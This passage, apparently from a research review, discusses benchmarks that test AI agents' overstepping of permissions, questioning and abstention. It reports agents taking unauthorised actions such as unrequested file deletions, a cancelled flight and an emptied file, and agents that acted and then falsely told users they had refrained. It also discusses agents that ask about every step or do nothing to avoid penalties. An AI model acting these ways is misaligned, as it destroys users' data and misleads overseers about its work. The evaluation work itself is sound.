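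The timing of the questions also complicates the comparison. In 313 runs, the agent overstepped and also asked the user a question. In 214 of these (68%), every question came after the first unauthorised action, too late to prevent it. If those runs are counted as not having asked in time, the rates of overstepping become 4.9% with a question and 25.2% without, which makes asking look far more effective. But this comparison is biased too, because an agent that oversteps on its second step has had almost no time to ask first, while one that never oversteps has the whole run to ask.

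The simulated user was also more reliable than real users. It had a list of the forbidden actions, refused every one the agent proposed and could not get tired. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, real people approved 24% to 55% of forbidden actions. Zhang and colleagues say researchers need to study real users before anyone treats the lower rate as a benefit of asking.

When an agent asks before deleting something and the user refuses, the question very likely makes a difference, but the size of the effect is unknown. Researchers could measure it by giving agents the same tasks and randomly switching the ability to ask on or off. They could also restart an agent from the same point with and without a question, as Huang and colleagues did to measure how much a question helps.

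### Tests that penalise needless questions

An agent could avoid overstepping in both tests by doing nothing, though both report task completion separately, which would reveal this. But neither penalizes questions, so an agent that asked AuthorizationBench's patient user about every step could score very well if it finished in time.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) solves part of this problem by testing agents on pairs of tasks. In one task, the agent should do as it is told. The other differs in a single detail that gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask. For example, a user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a document, but an official register lists the 2025 version as the approved one. The agent passes only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores no more than 25%.

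The 17 models passed an average of 45.7% of the 263 pairs, and none passed more than 60%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. The models went ahead on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done, but held back on only 59.1% of the others. They were no more likely to hold back when the task would change something than when it only called for a report. These models date from May 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

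Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, agents acted and then told the user they had refrained. A tester who read only the final message would have counted these runs as successes, so a test has to check what the agent did. In 74% of the failures where the warning sign appeared only during the work, the agent had seen the sign and carried on, so looking harder for signs wouldn't have prevented most of these failures.

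Liu and colleagues count a refusal and a question as equally good, although a question lets the user correct the system and get the task done. They also don't distinguish between one question and ten. One test in *When and What to Ask* (2026) has the same limitation, because it measures how often a model asks at least one question about a vague task and how often it answers a clear one directly.

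*AM-Bench* (2026) gives more credit to agents that ask. When an agent asks a question during a run, the benchmark estimates what the question would have achieved by assigning that run the average result of three runs with complete instructions. This assumes the user's answer would have supplied all the missing information, and the formula deducts nothing for the user's time.

For the office, a designer could combine the pairs with the cost curve. One envelope might be empty, and an otherwise identical one might have a handwritten note showing at the top. The robot would lose 1 unit for each question, 2 for keeping the empty envelope and 100 or more for throwing away the note. To score well, it would have to tell the envelopes apart without asking about both.

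### What the failure rates mean for ordinary use

Researchers choose tasks that are likely to cause trouble, as they did in the experiments on how agents' notes spread a permission. These percentages therefore don't measure how likely an agent is to delete something important in ordinary use. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) went furthest, using a language model to reword ordinary coding tasks up to five times, until an agent completed the task but also did some harm. In one case, the user wanted a script that merged two files and could safely run more than once. The agent avoided merging the text twice by emptying the second file.

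This search produced 1,046 tasks, and the researchers kept the 150 with the highest quality scores. Four stronger agents not used in the search completed 95.1% of these tasks on average, but only 37.0% without causing the harm. The results show that stronger agents still cause harm on tasks found using weaker ones, and that a task-completion score can miss the damage entirely. Because Chen and colleagues selected the tasks for harm, the 37.0% doesn't measure how often ordinary coding jobs go wrong.

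Zhang and colleagues' estimate that an agent will exceed its permission in one of every five delegated tasks applies only to tasks like theirs, which all include some pressure to overstep. Their repeated runs suggest that the risk varies greatly between tasks. They ran 30 tasks three times with every combination of model and program. If each run had an independent 19% chance of going out of bounds, 47% of these sets of three would have included a failure. Only 24% did, so the failures were concentrated in particular tasks. A designer with a limited budget will therefore usually learn more from testing many kinds of item once than from testing a few kinds repeatedly.

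The file tasks in *SWE-Misbehavior* are closer to routine work. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to delete a named file, move a piece of code, or find and delete a file that didn't belong, which the researchers had planted from another project. In the last task, agents sometimes deleted the wrong file because they hadn't checked which files the rest of the code used. Across the file tasks, agents made unrequested deletions in 3.5% to 24% of runs, depending on the program and the model, all of which dated from 2025.

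The combination with the lowest rate, the program Agno running Gemini 2.5 Flash, also failed to do what the user asked in 70.5% of runs. It may have deleted few files by mistake partly because it got so little done. Across all the tasks in the test, written rules telling agents to be careful lowered unrequested deletions from 7.0% to 4.5% in OpenHands but raised them from 3.3% to 5.0% in another program, smolagents.

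Difficult tasks like these help designers find out how an agent fails. To learn how often it fails in a particular office, the designer needs to take a random sample of the jobs people there actually give it and hold each deletion until the file's owner has checked it. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of those deletions are mistakes, the designer would need to have 299 randomly chosen deletions checked and find that none involved a file its owner wanted to keep.
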